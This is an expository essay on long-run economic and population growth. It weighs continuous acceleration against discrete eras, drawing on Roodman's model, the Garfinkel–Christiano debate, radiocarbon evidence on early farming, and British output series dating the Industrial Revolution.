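Standard growth theory avoids this outcome by assuming that technology improves at a fixed pace, regardless of how much the economy invests in it. Roodman considers steady growth harder to explain than acceleration, because it practically never occurs in his equations once every input depends on output.

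Roodman fitted the model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. The series starts with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in all, and ends at $73.6 trillion. He dropped De Long's multiplier for new kinds of goods, reasoning that goods also improved before 1800, and gave the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones. His preferred estimate of *B* was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Other choices of dates gave values from 0.43 to 0.63, and shifting the older figures up or down to allow for their uncertainty gave 0.49 to 0.62. Bellina and colleagues fitted a different model to world output since AD 700, using a curve equivalent to *B* = 0.5.

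So the series as a whole rules out a *B* of zero, which would mean steady growth throughout history. But this isn't evidence against Hanson's model, in which growth also rises enormously between the Stone Age and the present, because a single curve fitted to a few large steps would also have a positive *B*.

Running the fitted model forward from 10,000 BC many times produces very different histories. One of twenty runs takes off before 3000 BC, and others still haven't by AD 5000. The median takeoff date is 1527. When the runs start from actual output in 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047. Roodman reads this as a sign that the world economy is unstable, rather than as a literal forecast. In his view, it may grow hugely, most plausibly through artificial intelligence, or it may collapse.

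The model does less well over longer stretches of the past. When fitted to data starting in one million BC, it gives early humans a 98% chance of never taking off. Either our ancestors were very lucky or, as Roodman thinks likely, one set of parameters cannot describe the periods both before and after language.

The most telling test concerns the Industrial Revolution. Roodman fitted the model to data up to 1700 and used it to predict output in 1820. Actual output was higher than in 95% of the simulated histories. Counting equally extreme results in either direction, the p-value is about 0.1. This means little on its own, since one or two of Roodman's 14 test dates should be that far out by chance.

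But he then added the figure for 1820 and predicted 1870, and again actual output was above the 90th percentile. The same happened for 1913. If the errors were independent, the chance of any three given dates in a row landing that high would be 1 in 1,000, and the chance of such a run somewhere among 14 dates would be at most about 1 in 80.

The repetition of the misses matters more than the size of any one of them, because the model predicts growth from the current level of output. If the Industrial Revolution had raised output only once, the model would have started from that higher level in 1820 and predicted 1870 correctly. Instead, nineteenth-century growth was persistently faster than the earlier relationship between output and growth implied, as we would expect from a discontinuity. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, although he thinks his model is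 still the best statistical description of the whole series.

### The argument over priors

In the discussion of Ben Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that continuous acceleration deserves the higher prior, meaning that it should be considered more plausible before looking at the evidence. The prior matters a lot here because the evidence is so poor.

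Part of his case is about free parameters, the numbers a modeller can adjust to fit the data. Hanson's joined model has eight, while Roodman's has three, plus one for the size of the shocks. A model with more free parameters can match more possible histories, so matching the real one is weaker evidence for it. Someone who finds three eras as plausible as smooth acceleration must also divide that plausibility among a far larger number of specific versions.

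Christiano also argues that a model of three steady eras fits poorly after 1500, the only period for which Garfinkel considers the figures reliable. In Kremer's table, population growth was 0.25% a year in the sixteenth century, 0.33% in the early eighteenth, 0.58% in the early nineteenth and 1.8% in the 1950s. Growth had setbacks, but it did not make a single jump from one steady rate to another. Christiano suspects that people take the eras seriously mainly because of a folk belief in two great revolutions. He thinks Garfinkel can't dismiss ancient population figures as guesswork and then rely on a belief based on much the same guesswork.

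Another participant replied that the transitions have known, specific causes, whereas explanations of smooth acceleration are vague and rely on abstractions like "knowledge" and "capital". Garfinkel listed some ways pre-industrial economies differed from modern ones. They ran on plants and muscle, news travelled no faster than a horse or a ship, almost nobody had an education, and organised research barely existed. Christiano answered that a long list weakens the case for a discontinuity. If seven separate things drive growth, they would normally change at different times, and their combined effect would be smooth. He finds farming easier to accept as a discontinuity because it has one obvious cause. Farmed food can increase faster than foraged food, and total growth jumps once farmed food makes up a large share.

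Garfinkel responds that the changes did happen together, within a few centuries, and that some caused others. He cites the economic historian Robert Allen's account of England, where expanding trade raised wages, which together with cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and those machines led to further research. Garfinkel also sees no reason why a transition that spread unevenly around the world should follow a tidy formula in the years after 1500. The arrival of crops from the Americas, a one-off event, also raised population in those years. The rising growth rates could therefore be part of a long transition as easily as the continuation of an ancient trend.

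This seems right about the period after 1500, so the question has to be settled with data from earlier centuries, and those data can't settle it. When Garfinkel estimated *B* from population data ending in 1700, the plausible range was about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes both steady growth and considerable acceleration. The range excludes Kremer's value of 1, but Roodman objects that Garfinkel argues mostly against that value, when any *B* above zero is enough for runaway growth. Christiano accepts that the figure for AD 1 may be too uncertain to show whether growth accelerated within the farming era.

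By the end, the positions had moved closer. Garfinkel considers a great transition at least about as plausible as noisy acceleration, but does not claim it is much more plausible. Christiano pictures acceleration arriving at random intervals, and asks whether "revolutions" are just the fast periods that historians later mark off. Roodman grants that the accelerations may be best seen as episodic and that the episodes may all be over, but he points out that Hanson's episodes also lead to runaway growth if they continue.

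The argument about parameters favours the simpler model only if that model fits about as well. In Roodman's own test, the simpler model was wrong in the same direction three times in a row, which weakens the argument. Christiano expects that Roodman's model would still beat a version of the three eras with random shocks added, but Roodman had not built such a version.

### The slowdown since the 1960s

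World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Kremer's full theory allows for this. Once technology improves faster than population can grow, incomes rise, and at high incomes people choose to have fewer children. Slower population growth alone therefore can't refute the idea that people produce ideas and ideas produce growth. But Kremer published the theory after the decline had begun, so it doesn't count as a successful forecast.

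Two of the papers from 2025 re-examine the population record, including the slowdown. Yakovenko plots 1 divided by population, which turns von Foerster's curve into a straight line that falls to zero. The data follow such a line only from about 1700 to 2000. Growth was roughly steady until 3000 BC, with population doubling about every 1,900 years, and then sped up gently until about 1700. Yakovenko dates the change to the faster curve to 1693 and attributes it to industry and fossil fuels.

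Where the two curves meet, population growth jumps from about 0.09% a year on the slower curve to 0.39% on the faster one. This jump, which would be a clear discontinuity, comes partly from joining two curves at a point. In Kremer's table, growth rose only from 0.23% in the late seventeenth century to 0.33% in the early eighteenth. The steady growth before 3000 BC is also doubtful, because Yakovenko's early figures come from a database whose makers, according to Roodman, mostly filled the gaps between older estimates. Roodman refused to use it because a curve fitted to filled-in numbers may only recover the method used to fill them in.

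Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues reach similar dates by plotting the growth rate. In their analysis, von Foerster's curve holds from about 1680 to 1966. Since then the growth rate has fallen steadily, and the population has risen by a nearly constant number each year, about 83 million on average between 1990 and 2023. Before 1680, they find that periods of steady growth, such as 5500 to 1700 BC and AD 1100 to 1680, alternated with periods of accelerating growth. These older patterns deserve little trust, because the researchers had to smooth conflicting estimates into 206 points before they could calculate growth rates, and smoothing can create false patterns.

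The papers disagree more about the future. Yakovenko predicts that population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and drop to 5.8 billion by 2062, while Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues' curve has no peak. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko's forecast follows from choosing a curve whose fall mirrors its rise. It already looks wrong, because the population was 8.06 billion in 2023 and, growing at a little under 1% a year, would have passed 8.23 billion by 2026.

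Both papers limit von Foerster's curve to about three centuries. This counts against continuous acceleration as a law of all history and fits the idea that something changed around the time of industrialization.

The slowdown in output is more damaging to the acceleration model, because falling birth rates do not fully explain it. With B = 0.55 and output reaching infinity in 2047, the acceleration equation implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019. Actual growth averaged 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. In Roodman's series of tests, the four most recent results, all since 1990, are low. Output per person in the United States, long one of the richest economies, has grown very steadily since 1820, averaging 1.7% a year, even though the world economy became many times larger.

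A model of steady eras fits this better, because in it growth levels off once a transition is complete. But Hanson's joined model, which is one version of this idea, has erred in the same direction as Roodman's. The version that fits best is one in which the industrial era reached its full growth rate some time in the twentieth century.

Defenders of acceleration can reply that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and Roodman thinks the present one might be a pause lasting a century or so. But a pause now covers much more growth than a pause in the Middle Ages did. Under Roodman's estimate, each doubling of output should raise the growth rate by 46%. Output grew by only a small fraction of a doubling in a medieval century, so his equation implied hardly any change in the growth rate. In the two decades after 2000, output doubled and growth did not speed up.

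## Archaeological and genetic evidence on the coming of farming

Hanson's eras and Roodman's acceleration both depend on population figures for periods with almost no censuses. Since the late 1980s, archaeologists have been building a different kind of record from thousands of dated remains. This record contradicts parts of the usual account of farming, though it also has serious faults.

### Where the ancient figures come from

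In 1960 the ecologist Edward Deevey published estimates of world population going back a million years. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published their *Atlas of World Population History* in 1978. Kremer combined the two and added United Nations figures for recent decades. The guesses that Hanson dropped from De Long's series came from Deevey.

There is very little evidence of population size from before the Roman and Chinese censuses. In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Garfinkel reports that Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC seem to derive from "a single speculative paragraph" in a book published decades earlier. Kremer, De Long and Roodman all put the world population in 10,000 BC at 4 million, but they drew on the same literature, so their agreement doesn't confirm the figure. Even modern figures can be unreliable. Garfinkel recalls that as late as the 1970s, estimates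 of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%.

The case for acceleration within the farming era depends on Kremer's estimate of 170 million people in AD 1, which Christiano notes could easily be wrong by a factor of more than 1.5. The table below varies only that estimate, keeping the population at 4 million in 10,000 BC and 425 million in 1500.

| People in AD 1 | Yearly growth, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Yearly growth, AD 1 to 1500 |
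|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.033% | 0.088% |
| 170 million | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 255 million | 0.042% | 0.034% |

With the lowest figure, growth is more than two and a half times as fast after AD 1 as before, but with the highest it is slower. The error affects the later period's growth rate much more because it is spread over only 1,500 years rather than 10,000. If the later period ends in 1600 instead, even the highest figure gives a slight acceleration.

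Christiano had thought that growth after AD 1 must have been faster than before. If the population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000 times. That would imply only about 13,000 people on Earth in 10,000 BC, which nobody believes. But if the population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase, which is quite possible.

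### From dated remains to a population curve

The archaeologist John Rick proposed in 1987 that radiocarbon dates could show how population changed. *Demographic dynamics between 5500 and 3500 calBP (3550–1550 BCE)* explains the underlying assumption that more people leave more sites, and more sites yield more dates.

Living things absorb radioactive carbon-14, which decays at a known rate after they die, so the amount left in a piece of charcoal or bone gives its age. But the share of carbon-14 in the air has varied, so archaeologists need a calibration curve, built largely from tree rings of known age, to convert the raw age into calendar years. Each calibrated date is a spread of probability over many years. Archaeologists add up these spreads for thousands of samples to produce a summed probability distribution, and use its height at each date as a proxy for relative population size.

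Calibrating radiocarbon dates can create false peaks, because the calibration curve has flat and steep stretches that spread some dates out and bunch others together. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, tested for this by comparing 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado with 1,000 simulated sets of dates from a steadily growing population. Some of the largest spikes, including those around 9,500 and 12,700 years ago, probably came from the calibration curve, but many smaller swings were still too large to be artefacts.

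Old material is also more likely to have rotted or washed away, which makes early populations look too small and growth look too fast. The standard correction assumes that the amount surviving from *t* years ago is proportional to (t + 2,176) to the power −1.39. If people left equal amounts at both times, about 2.4 times as much would survive from 6,000 years ago as from 13,000 years ago. Applying the correction lowered the estimated growth rate in Wyoming and Colorado from 0.053% to 0.041% a year.

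Uneven digging is harder to correct. In *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations*, Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2024) used a worldwide database of dates and found that southern Asia had many dates from 8,000 to 4,000 years ago and none before or after. They suspected that this reflected what researchers had chosen to date. They kept the eight of 17 regions that seemed least affected.

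Some statisticians reject summed distributions. *A New Approach to Radiocarbon Summarisation* (2025) calls the distributions "not rigorous or robust" and finds that the usual confidence intervals do not solve the problem. Its proposed replacement treats dated samples as random events whose rate can change at particular times, and estimates those times together with the calendar dates. It still requires representative samples. Crema (2022), in *Statistical Inference of Prehistoric Demography from Frequency Distributions of Radiocarbon Dates*, finds no ready-made solution to many of the analytical problems.

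The method has passed some checks against other evidence. In the American Southwest, where wood from old buildings can often be dated by its rings, *Dendrochronological dates confirm a Late Prehistoric population decline in the American Southwest* found the same late prehistoric decline that radiocarbon had indicated. So counts of radiocarbon dates can detect large population changes, at least where samples are plentiful.

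### Foragers and farmers growing at the same rate

Zahid and colleagues found that the hunter-gatherer population of Wyoming and Colorado grew by about 0.041% a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, doubling roughly every 1,700 years. Early European farming populations grew at about the same rate, as did the populations of Australia and of North America as a whole. They concluded that farming did not raise the long-run growth rate, and suggested that world climate or human biology had kept the rate near 0.04% for most of the past 12,000 years.

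They also compared this rate with the 0.043% given by published estimates of world population. They treated the match as an independent check because those estimates do not use radiocarbon. The check is weak, though, if the estimates rest on the same kind of guesswork as Kremer's, which give 0.037% for much the same period.

The population in Wyoming and Colorado was within a factor of 1.5 of the steady growth curve about 90% of the time. Over a typical century, though, it rose or fell more than ten times as fast as the long-run average. Zahid and colleagues thought something must have kept births and deaths in balance. With the survival rates of modern foragers, a growth rate of 0.04% requires 4.11 births per woman, and 4.15 births would double the growth rate. The numbers are uncertain, but any growth this slow would be just as sensitive to small changes.

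This seems to support rough equilibrium, in the sense of a return to a steady growth path, though with two limitations. Zahid and colleagues fitted the curve only to the 7,000 years in which growth looked steady. Over the next 3,000 years the count levelled off and then fell, perhaps because people moved away. The comparison with Europe also uses long averages, which could hide a surge after farming arrived if a decline followed. Zahid and colleagues allow for that possibility.

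The forager growth rate is a bigger difficulty for Hanson. A doubling time of 1,700 years is about 130 times shorter than the 224,000 years that his joined model gives for foragers, and much closer to the 909 years it gives for farming. If the dates are even roughly right, much of the increase in growth that Hanson attributes to farming had already happened among foragers.

Forager populations also could not have grown at 0.04% a year for very long before that. Counting back from 4 million people in 10,000 BC at this rate gives only 10,000 people around 25,000 BC, so growth must have been much slower for most of the hunting era. It may have risen as the ice age ended and people settled the Americas. That would fit Hanson's later suggestion of a gradual acceleration better than his original curve.

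### Evidence from genes

Genetic data might show whether populations expanded before farming. Two people from a small population are more likely to share a recent ancestor than two people from a large one, so they tend to differ by fewer mutations. Geneticists can use the differences among living people to estimate how many ancestors they had at various times. These estimates are of the "effective" population, the number of breeding people who would produce that much diversity if they mated at random. It is usually far smaller than the actual population, and the dates assigned to the estimates depend on the assumed mutation rate.

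Zahid and colleagues attribute contradictory results about farming to these uncertainties. Some studies of living people's genes find that populations grew rapidly after farming began, while others find that the major expansions started earlier. Genetic evidence therefore can't settle the disagreement about growth rates, but it is better at showing whether newcomers replaced the people of a region. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* (Seersholm, Ramsøe and colleagues, 2026) links one such replacement to the Neolithic decline, a fall in Europe's farming population about 5,000 years ago.

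### Booms and crashes among foragers

Recent forager populations have grown much faster than 0.04% a year. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, collected rates for several groups, most between 1% and 2%. At 1%, a hundred people would become a billion in about 1,600 years. Anthropologists call this discrepancy the forager population paradox.

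Tallavaara and Jørgensen found equally fast growth in tax records of the Sámi, who lived mainly by hunting and gathering in northern Scandinavia. These records predate modern medicine, which could explain more recent growth. Between 1553 and 1752, the Sámi population repeatedly grew by 1% to 3% a year and then crashed. One crash followed raids during a war between Sweden and Russia. Another, from 1645 to 1655, came after rapid growth, when Sámi communities were complaining of hunger and scarce game.

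To test whether archaeologists could detect such swings, Tallavaara and Jørgensen simulated a population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years. They drew 5,000 dates from it, added realistic errors and made a summed distribution. The booms and crashes disappeared, leaving only the slow change in the average population, which in the simulation depended on how much food the land produced. On their account, 0.04% measures how fast the land's capacity to support foragers was rising, and has little to do with how fast families were growing.

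Growth rates fall as the period of measurement gets longer:

| Population | Period measured | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ache foragers, Paraguay | 40 years | 2% | 35 years |
| Kuril Islands foragers | 500 years | 0.2% | 350 years |
| Australian foragers | 5,000 years | 0.04% | 1,700 years |
| Wyoming and Colorado foragers | 7,000 years | 0.041% | 1,700 years |
| All humans in Hanson's hunting era | about two million years | 0.0003% | 224,000 years |

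Farming populations show the same pattern. Rice farmers on the Japanese island of Kyushu grew by about 2% a year at first, while the world's population grew by about 0.06% a year from AD 1 to 1500. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* warns that the Kyushu rate is high partly because it covers a short period. Hanson measured growth in the hunting era over two million years and in the farming era over only a few thousand, so some of the difference between his two rates may come from the length of the eras.

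Booms and crashes can reconcile all these numbers. Suppose a population grows by 1% a year and loses half its people in each crash. If crashes come every 72 years, it grows by 0.04% a year in the long run. If they come every 69.3 years, it grows at Hanson's rate of 0.0003%. But random disasters are unlikely to come at such exact intervals for thousands of years. A food limit would balance growth and losses without such exact timing, because people would run short of food whenever they became too numerous.

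Disasters alone may also be too rare to offset rapid population growth. *Stochastic models support rapid peopling of Late Pleistocene Sahul*, a study of how people settled ice-age Australia and New Guinea, assumes that each generation has a 14% chance of a catastrophe that kills half the population. With generations of 28 years, such catastrophes would reduce the population by about 0.35% a year on average. That would cancel the 0.26% annual growth of the Dobe !Kung of southern Africa, but not growth of 1% to 3%.

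The result is a rough equilibrium in the *level* of population. Foragers return to the number that the land can feed, and their long-run growth rate is only the rate at which that number changes. There is no particular reason for that rate to have stayed constant through two million years of ice ages. *Large scale and regional demographic responses to climatic changes in Europe* finds that the number of dated forager sites in Europe fell by more than half when the climate turned cold again at the end of the last ice age. Hanson's forager doubling time is best understood as an average over very different conditions.

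### The surge after farming

Cemeteries also provide evidence that populations grew faster after farming began, without relying on counts of radiocarbon dates. A growing population has many children, so a larger share of its graves hold young people. Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014), in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, found that this share rose when farming arrived, as did the number of radiocarbon dates. This conflicts with Zahid and colleagues' conclusion only if the faster growth lasted, and researchers can't tell from the graves how many more people died. Zahid and colleagues note that women may have had about two more children each without any lasting effect on growth if deaths soon rose as well.

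The surges seem to have been temporary. In the central Mediterranean, *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* used 5,263 dates from 1,330 sites. The curve rises from about 8,100 years ago, peaks 600 years later and then declines for about a thousand years. We would expect this pattern if farming raised the number of people the land could feed and the population overshot that number.

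Lima and colleagues go further and argue that neither farming nor industry was unique. In their eight regions, both foragers and farmers had waves of growth lasting 365 years on average. In their model, growth per generation is R − cN − w/N, where *N* is the population. As the population rises, cooperation among more people shrinks w/N and speeds up growth, until the competition term cN becomes large enough to slow it. Nearly all the waves fit this pattern, which they also see in the Industrial Revolution.

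But their method could have produced much of this result. They first averaged each curve over 200 years, which turns even random noise into smooth swings lasting centuries. They then fitted the model to periods of unbroken growth. In any such period, growth starts and ends near zero, so it has to rise and fall in between, whatever the cause. The fit is therefore weak evidence that the same process caused every wave, and it doesn't show that the waves were equally important.

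Freeman, Gil and colleagues (2024) propose a more cautious version of the idea in *A model of long-term population growth*. In their model, growth slows as the land fills up, until hardship pushes people to adopt a more productive way of getting food. Growth then jumps and starts to slow again. The population rises in waves for as long as new methods are available, and the start of farming is one of many such steps. They compared the model with evidence from central-western Argentina, where people took up farming to varying degrees over the past 3,000 years, but they call the test preliminary.

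Christiano doubts that radiocarbon counts can measure any of these surges, because people were changing how they lived and what they made. Settled farmers might leave more hearths, rubbish pits and grain per person than mobile foragers. If each person left twice as much datable material after a 500-year transition, the count would rise by 0.14% a year with no increase in population, more than three times the long-run rate. Spread over 7,000 years, the same change would add only 0.01% a year, so this bias would distort estimates of short surges much more than long-run averages. The bias also can't explain why Zahid and colleagues found no difference between foragers and farmers, since it would make farming populations appear to grow faster.

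Garfinkel gives about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are useless for deciding between continuous acceleration and a few big transitions. Otherwise, he considers them weak evidence against acceleration because they show separate surges in different regions. Roodman found this the most persuasive part of Garfinkel's work. Christiano replied that random versions of the acceleration model also produce curves that look like two separate growth rates joined together. He also objected that researchers seem to date the start of "intensive agriculture" to when the radiocarbon count begins to climb, and Garfinkel conceded that he didn't know whether they do.

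### How sudden was farming?

People began farming independently in about a dozen places, according to *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis*. *Millets, dogs, pigs and permanent settlement* reports that domesticating wild plants usually took millennia, as did coming to depend on crops more than on wild food.

*Population growth as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America*, by Elic Weitzel and Brian Codding, argues that population growth in the region came before plant domestication. According to Archaeology's *Study Suggests Population Growth Spurred Plant Domestication* (2016), they used more than 3,500 dates and found that the population nearly doubled about 6,900 years ago and kept growing rapidly until 5,200 years ago. People there domesticated plants only around 5,000 years ago. If the dating is right, farming can't have caused that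 growth, and crowding may have led people to farm.

Farming could still take over quickly where farmers moved in. *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* (Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues, 2025) models foragers and farmers competing for the same land. Each group grows until it fills the land available to it, and each loses people through contact with the other. Some foragers also become farmers. The researchers looked for the growth and loss rates that best reproduced the radiocarbon record in three regions.

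| Region | Dates used | Farmers outnumber foragers after | Foragers disappear after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Iberia | 69 | 175 years | 341 years |
| Kyushu | 58 | 417 years | 523 years |
| Denmark | 102 | 458 years | 735 years |

These are averages from small samples, and the model covered only outcomes in which farming survived. In more than half of the acceptable runs for Denmark, some foragers remained at the end. The times also exclude the period before farmers arrived. Farming stopped just south of Denmark for over a thousand years, then spread rapidly north around 4000 BC.

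The change was much slower across the world as a whole. Lima and colleagues put the main upward shift in population at about 10,440 years ago in the Middle East, 6,390 in Europe, 5,700 in East Asia and 2,600 in South Africa. They also found a shift about 2,300 years ago in Australia, where people did not take up farming, so these dates do not simply track the spread of farming.

Hanson's 2,400-year transition to farming counts as sudden because the forager economy in his model took far longer to double. But the foragers who lived just before farming, or alongside it, seem to have doubled in about 1,700 years. By that standard his transition was not sudden, though the takeovers in Iberia, Kyushu and Denmark were.

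The case for farming as a discontinuity is stronger if it rests on a change in what limits population growth. Tallavaara and Jørgensen argue that foragers cannot keep growing in number unless the land becomes more productive. Farmers can make it more productive by clearing fields, watering them and breeding better crops. Foragers could also get more food from the land, through means such as new tools and hunting methods, but not enough to feed the hundreds of millions of people alive by 1500.

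## National accounts and the dating of the Industrial Revolution

The Industrial Revolution, unlike the beginning of farming, can be studied through written records. English landlords, tax collectors and churches kept accounts from the thirteenth century onwards, and economic historians have used them to estimate output per person for every year since 1270. With these yearly estimates, they can look for the date when growth changed and assess how certain it is.

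### Output per person since the Middle Ages

Stephen Broadberry and four colleagues published the main set of estimates in 2015. *British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry 2022) describes how they estimated output by adding up its parts. For each crop they multiplied the area sown by the yield per acre, and for livestock the number of animals by what each animal produced. The figures for 1270 to 1492 come from accounts that estate managers drew up for their lords. Those for 1553 to 1720 come from inventories of what farmers owned when they died, and later ones from farmers' own accounts. No such source covers the sixty years after 1492, so the researchers estimated how much food people would have bought at the wages and prices of the time.

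For industry, the researchers used customs records of wool and cloth exports, lists of working blast furnaces, taxes on tin and counts of book titles. Services are harder to measure, so they assumed that housing and domestic service grew in line with population, which rules out any growth per person in either. The figures cover England until 1700 and Great Britain from 1700 to 1870.

The estimate of output per person for 1086 comes from Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of English property. Output per person seems to have been about 9% higher in 1270 than in 1086. But Broadberry had to assume that prices stayed the same from 1086 to 1166, because the price records start only in 1166. If prices rose by a tenth in those eighty years, the gain disappears.

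Few other countries have such full records. Broadberry (2020), in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, reports that historians of Italy and Spain mostly infer farm output from incomes and food prices, and other output from the share of people living in towns. Holland has direct estimates from 1510. Maddison's figures for the centuries before 1870 contain a good deal of what Broadberry calls "guesstimation". The British figures are better, but far from exact. Historians who grade such series by judgement call an estimate good if it is probably within 5% to 15% of the true value.

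### Slow growth in Britain, fast growth in the world

By Broadberry's figures, output per person grew by 0.13% a year from 1086 to 1700 and by 0.48% a year from 1700 to 1870. The doubling times are:

- 0.69 / 0.0013 = about 530 years
- 0.69 / 0.0048 = about 144 years

Output per person a little more than doubled in the six centuries before 1700, and did so again in the next 170 years. Growth clearly sped up, but by a factor of less than four. In Hanson's account, by contrast, world output grew sixty times as fast under industry as under farming.

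Population growth explains part of the gap. Britain's population grew by 0.84% a year after 1700, compared with 0.04% a year between the 1270s and 1700, while output per person was also rising. Growth in total output therefore rose sixfold, from 0.22% to 1.31% a year. Total output doubled more than three times between 1700 and 1870, whereas the farming world had needed about 900 years to double its output once.

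The rest of the gap comes from the places and periods Hanson compares. His farming rate of 0.077% is an average over the whole world and several millennia. England's total output was already growing nearly three times as fast before 1700, despite the plague. His industrial rate of 4.6% describes the world economy since about 1950, when population growth reached 2% a year and many poor countries could copy existing machines and methods. Britain industrialized first and had no other country to copy. Its total output grew by no more than 2.9% a year in any of the periods into which Broadberry divides the years since 1870.

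### Testing for a break

A structural break is a date at which the level or slope of a statistical trend changes by more than its usual variation explains. Charts are a poor guide to such dates, because random ups and downs always make some years look like turning points. Pereira (2010), in *Localized or Generalized Growth?*, used a formal test devised by the econometrician Timothy Vogelsang. In outline it works like this:

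1. Fit a single trend to the whole series, usually in logarithms, so that steady growth is a straight line.
2. Choose a year and fit the trend again, letting its level and slope change in that year.
3. Measure how much smaller the errors have become.
4. Repeat for every possible year, and keep the year with the biggest improvement.
5. Compare that improvement with a threshold that allows for the search.

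Suppose a single trend fitted to fifty years of output leaves a sum of squared errors of 100, and allowing a break in 1781 cuts it to 60. The new level and new slope together reduce the sum by 40, an average of 20 each. Fitting four parameters to fifty observations leaves 46 degrees of freedom, and the remaining 60 divided by 46 is about 1.3. Dividing 20 by this figure, before rounding, gives about 15.3. The test statistic is twice that, about 30.7, because the break adds two parameters.

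If a historian had named 1781 in advance, any score above about 6.4 would be significant at the usual 5% level, meaning that a series with no break would score that high only one time in twenty. But the researcher has tried nearly fifty dates and kept the best. If those were fifty independent tests, a series with no break would exceed 6.4 in at least one of them 92% of the time. Neighbouring dates give similar results, so the true figure is lower, though still far above 5%. Pereira's threshold for this kind of trend is 25.1, which is so high partly because it accounts for the search and partly because it allows for the possibility that shocks never fade.

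### Shocks that fade and shocks that last

After a shock, an economy may return to its old path, or the gain or loss may be permanent. Statisticians say a series has a unit root if every shock has a permanent effect on it. They test for this by checking whether growth tends to be slower after years above the trend and faster after years below it.

Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, studied output per person from 1270 to 1913, mostly using estimates by Broadberry's team. In their fitted equation, about 53% of a shock is left after one year and 28% after two. A typical year's shock is around 5.5%. If such shocks never faded, over a century they would typically add up to 5.5% times the square root of 100, or 55 log points, enough to leave an economy 70% above or 40% below where it would otherwise have been. A century of good luck could then look like an industrial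 revolution. If shocks fade within a few years, they can't build up this way, and a lasting change in growth needs another explanation.

The test therefore bears directly on rough equilibrium, in the sense of a return to a steady growth path, but its result depends on whether the trend is allowed to break. Crafts and Mills could not reject the hypothesis that every shock was permanent when they fitted a single trend to the whole period after 1663, but they rejected it for each part once they let the trend change slope in 1707 and 1822. An economy whose growth speeds up moves permanently away from any single straight trend line, so the acceleration looks the same as a series of permanent positive shocks.

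The opposite mistake is also possible, because almost any series will seem to return to its trend if the researcher allows the trend enough bends. Crafts and Mills chose the dates of the bends by eye, starting from Broadberry and his colleagues' account, and did not correct for doing so. Their evidence that the economy returned to trend is good, but weaker than the test results alone suggest.

### Two accelerations

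Crafts and Mills allowed for a one-off rise in the level of output per person at the Black Death and estimated these trends:

| Period | Growth per person, yearly | 95% range | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1663 | 0.03% | 0.00–0.06% | 2,300 years |
| 1663–1707 | 0.84% | 0.68–1.00% | 82 years |
| 1707–1822 | 0.27% | 0.21–0.33% | 260 years |
| 1822–1913 | 1.03% | 0.97–1.09% | 67 years |

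For four centuries there was practically no trend growth. Growth then accelerated in the 1660s, lost two-thirds of that increase after 1707, and accelerated again in the 1820s. The 1707 break is close to 1700, when the accounts switch from England to Great Britain and to a different index of industrial output, so some of the slowdown may come from the change of sources.

The ranges are narrow because the model assumes perfectly steady growth between breaks. Crafts and Mills also fitted a smooth trend that could bend at any time. Growth per person followed a similar course, peaking at about 1.25% a year in the mid-nineteenth century, but the margin of error was so wide that no two periods differed significantly. They reject this version because its estimates were consistent with zero trend growth even after the Industrial Revolution. That seems reasonable, but it means the narrow ranges come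 largely from assuming steady growth. Another team allowed two breaks in a series running to 2011 and dated them to 1582 and 1853.

The date of the Industrial Revolution also depends on whether one measures total output or output per person. Growth in total output rose from 0.60% to 2.04% a year in 1781, four decades before the second acceleration in output per person. In those decades the population grew so fast that most of the extra output went to feeding, clothing and housing more people.

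### Productivity from wages and population

In a Malthusian economy, output per person can stay flat even as productivity rises. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, looked for such productivity growth in England using estimates of population and the wages of unskilled building workers.

A plot of wages against population, decade by decade, shows wages rising from 1300 to 1450 as plagues halved the population. By 1630 both were back almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If methods of production had improved, the same number of workers should have earned more. Later in the seventeenth century, wages began to rise above their earlier level for the same number of people.

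To turn this into a measure of productivity, Bouscasse and colleagues needed to know how much extra people lower wages. They took the answer from the Black Death, when wages rose by roughly 0.7% for every 1% fall in population. In the simplest version of their model,

productivity growth = wage growth + 0.7 × population growth

By Broadberry's figures, the population grew by 0.51% a year in the first half of the seventeenth century, while output per person fell by 0.10% a year. If wages moved with output per person, productivity still grew by about 0.26% a year. So productivity could have started growing around 1600 even though output per person did not start growing until the 1660s. But the same calculation gives productivity growth of about 0.4% a year for the century and a half before 1600, when wages fell but Broadberry's estimates of output per person did not. Dating the start of productivity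 growth to 1600 therefore depends on trusting the wage records over the output estimates.

Their main estimates are zero productivity growth before 1600, 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. They fixed the later break in advance and searched for the earlier one between 1550 and 1800. The most likely single date for the start of growth is 1600, but in the simplest version the probability that growth began before 1640 is 60%, and the probability that it began before 1680 is 73%.

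The size of the second acceleration depends on the model:

| Version | 1600 to early 1800s, per decade | After 1810, per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 4% | 19% |
| With capital added | 3% | 16% |
| With land also becoming less important after 1760 | 2% | 5% |

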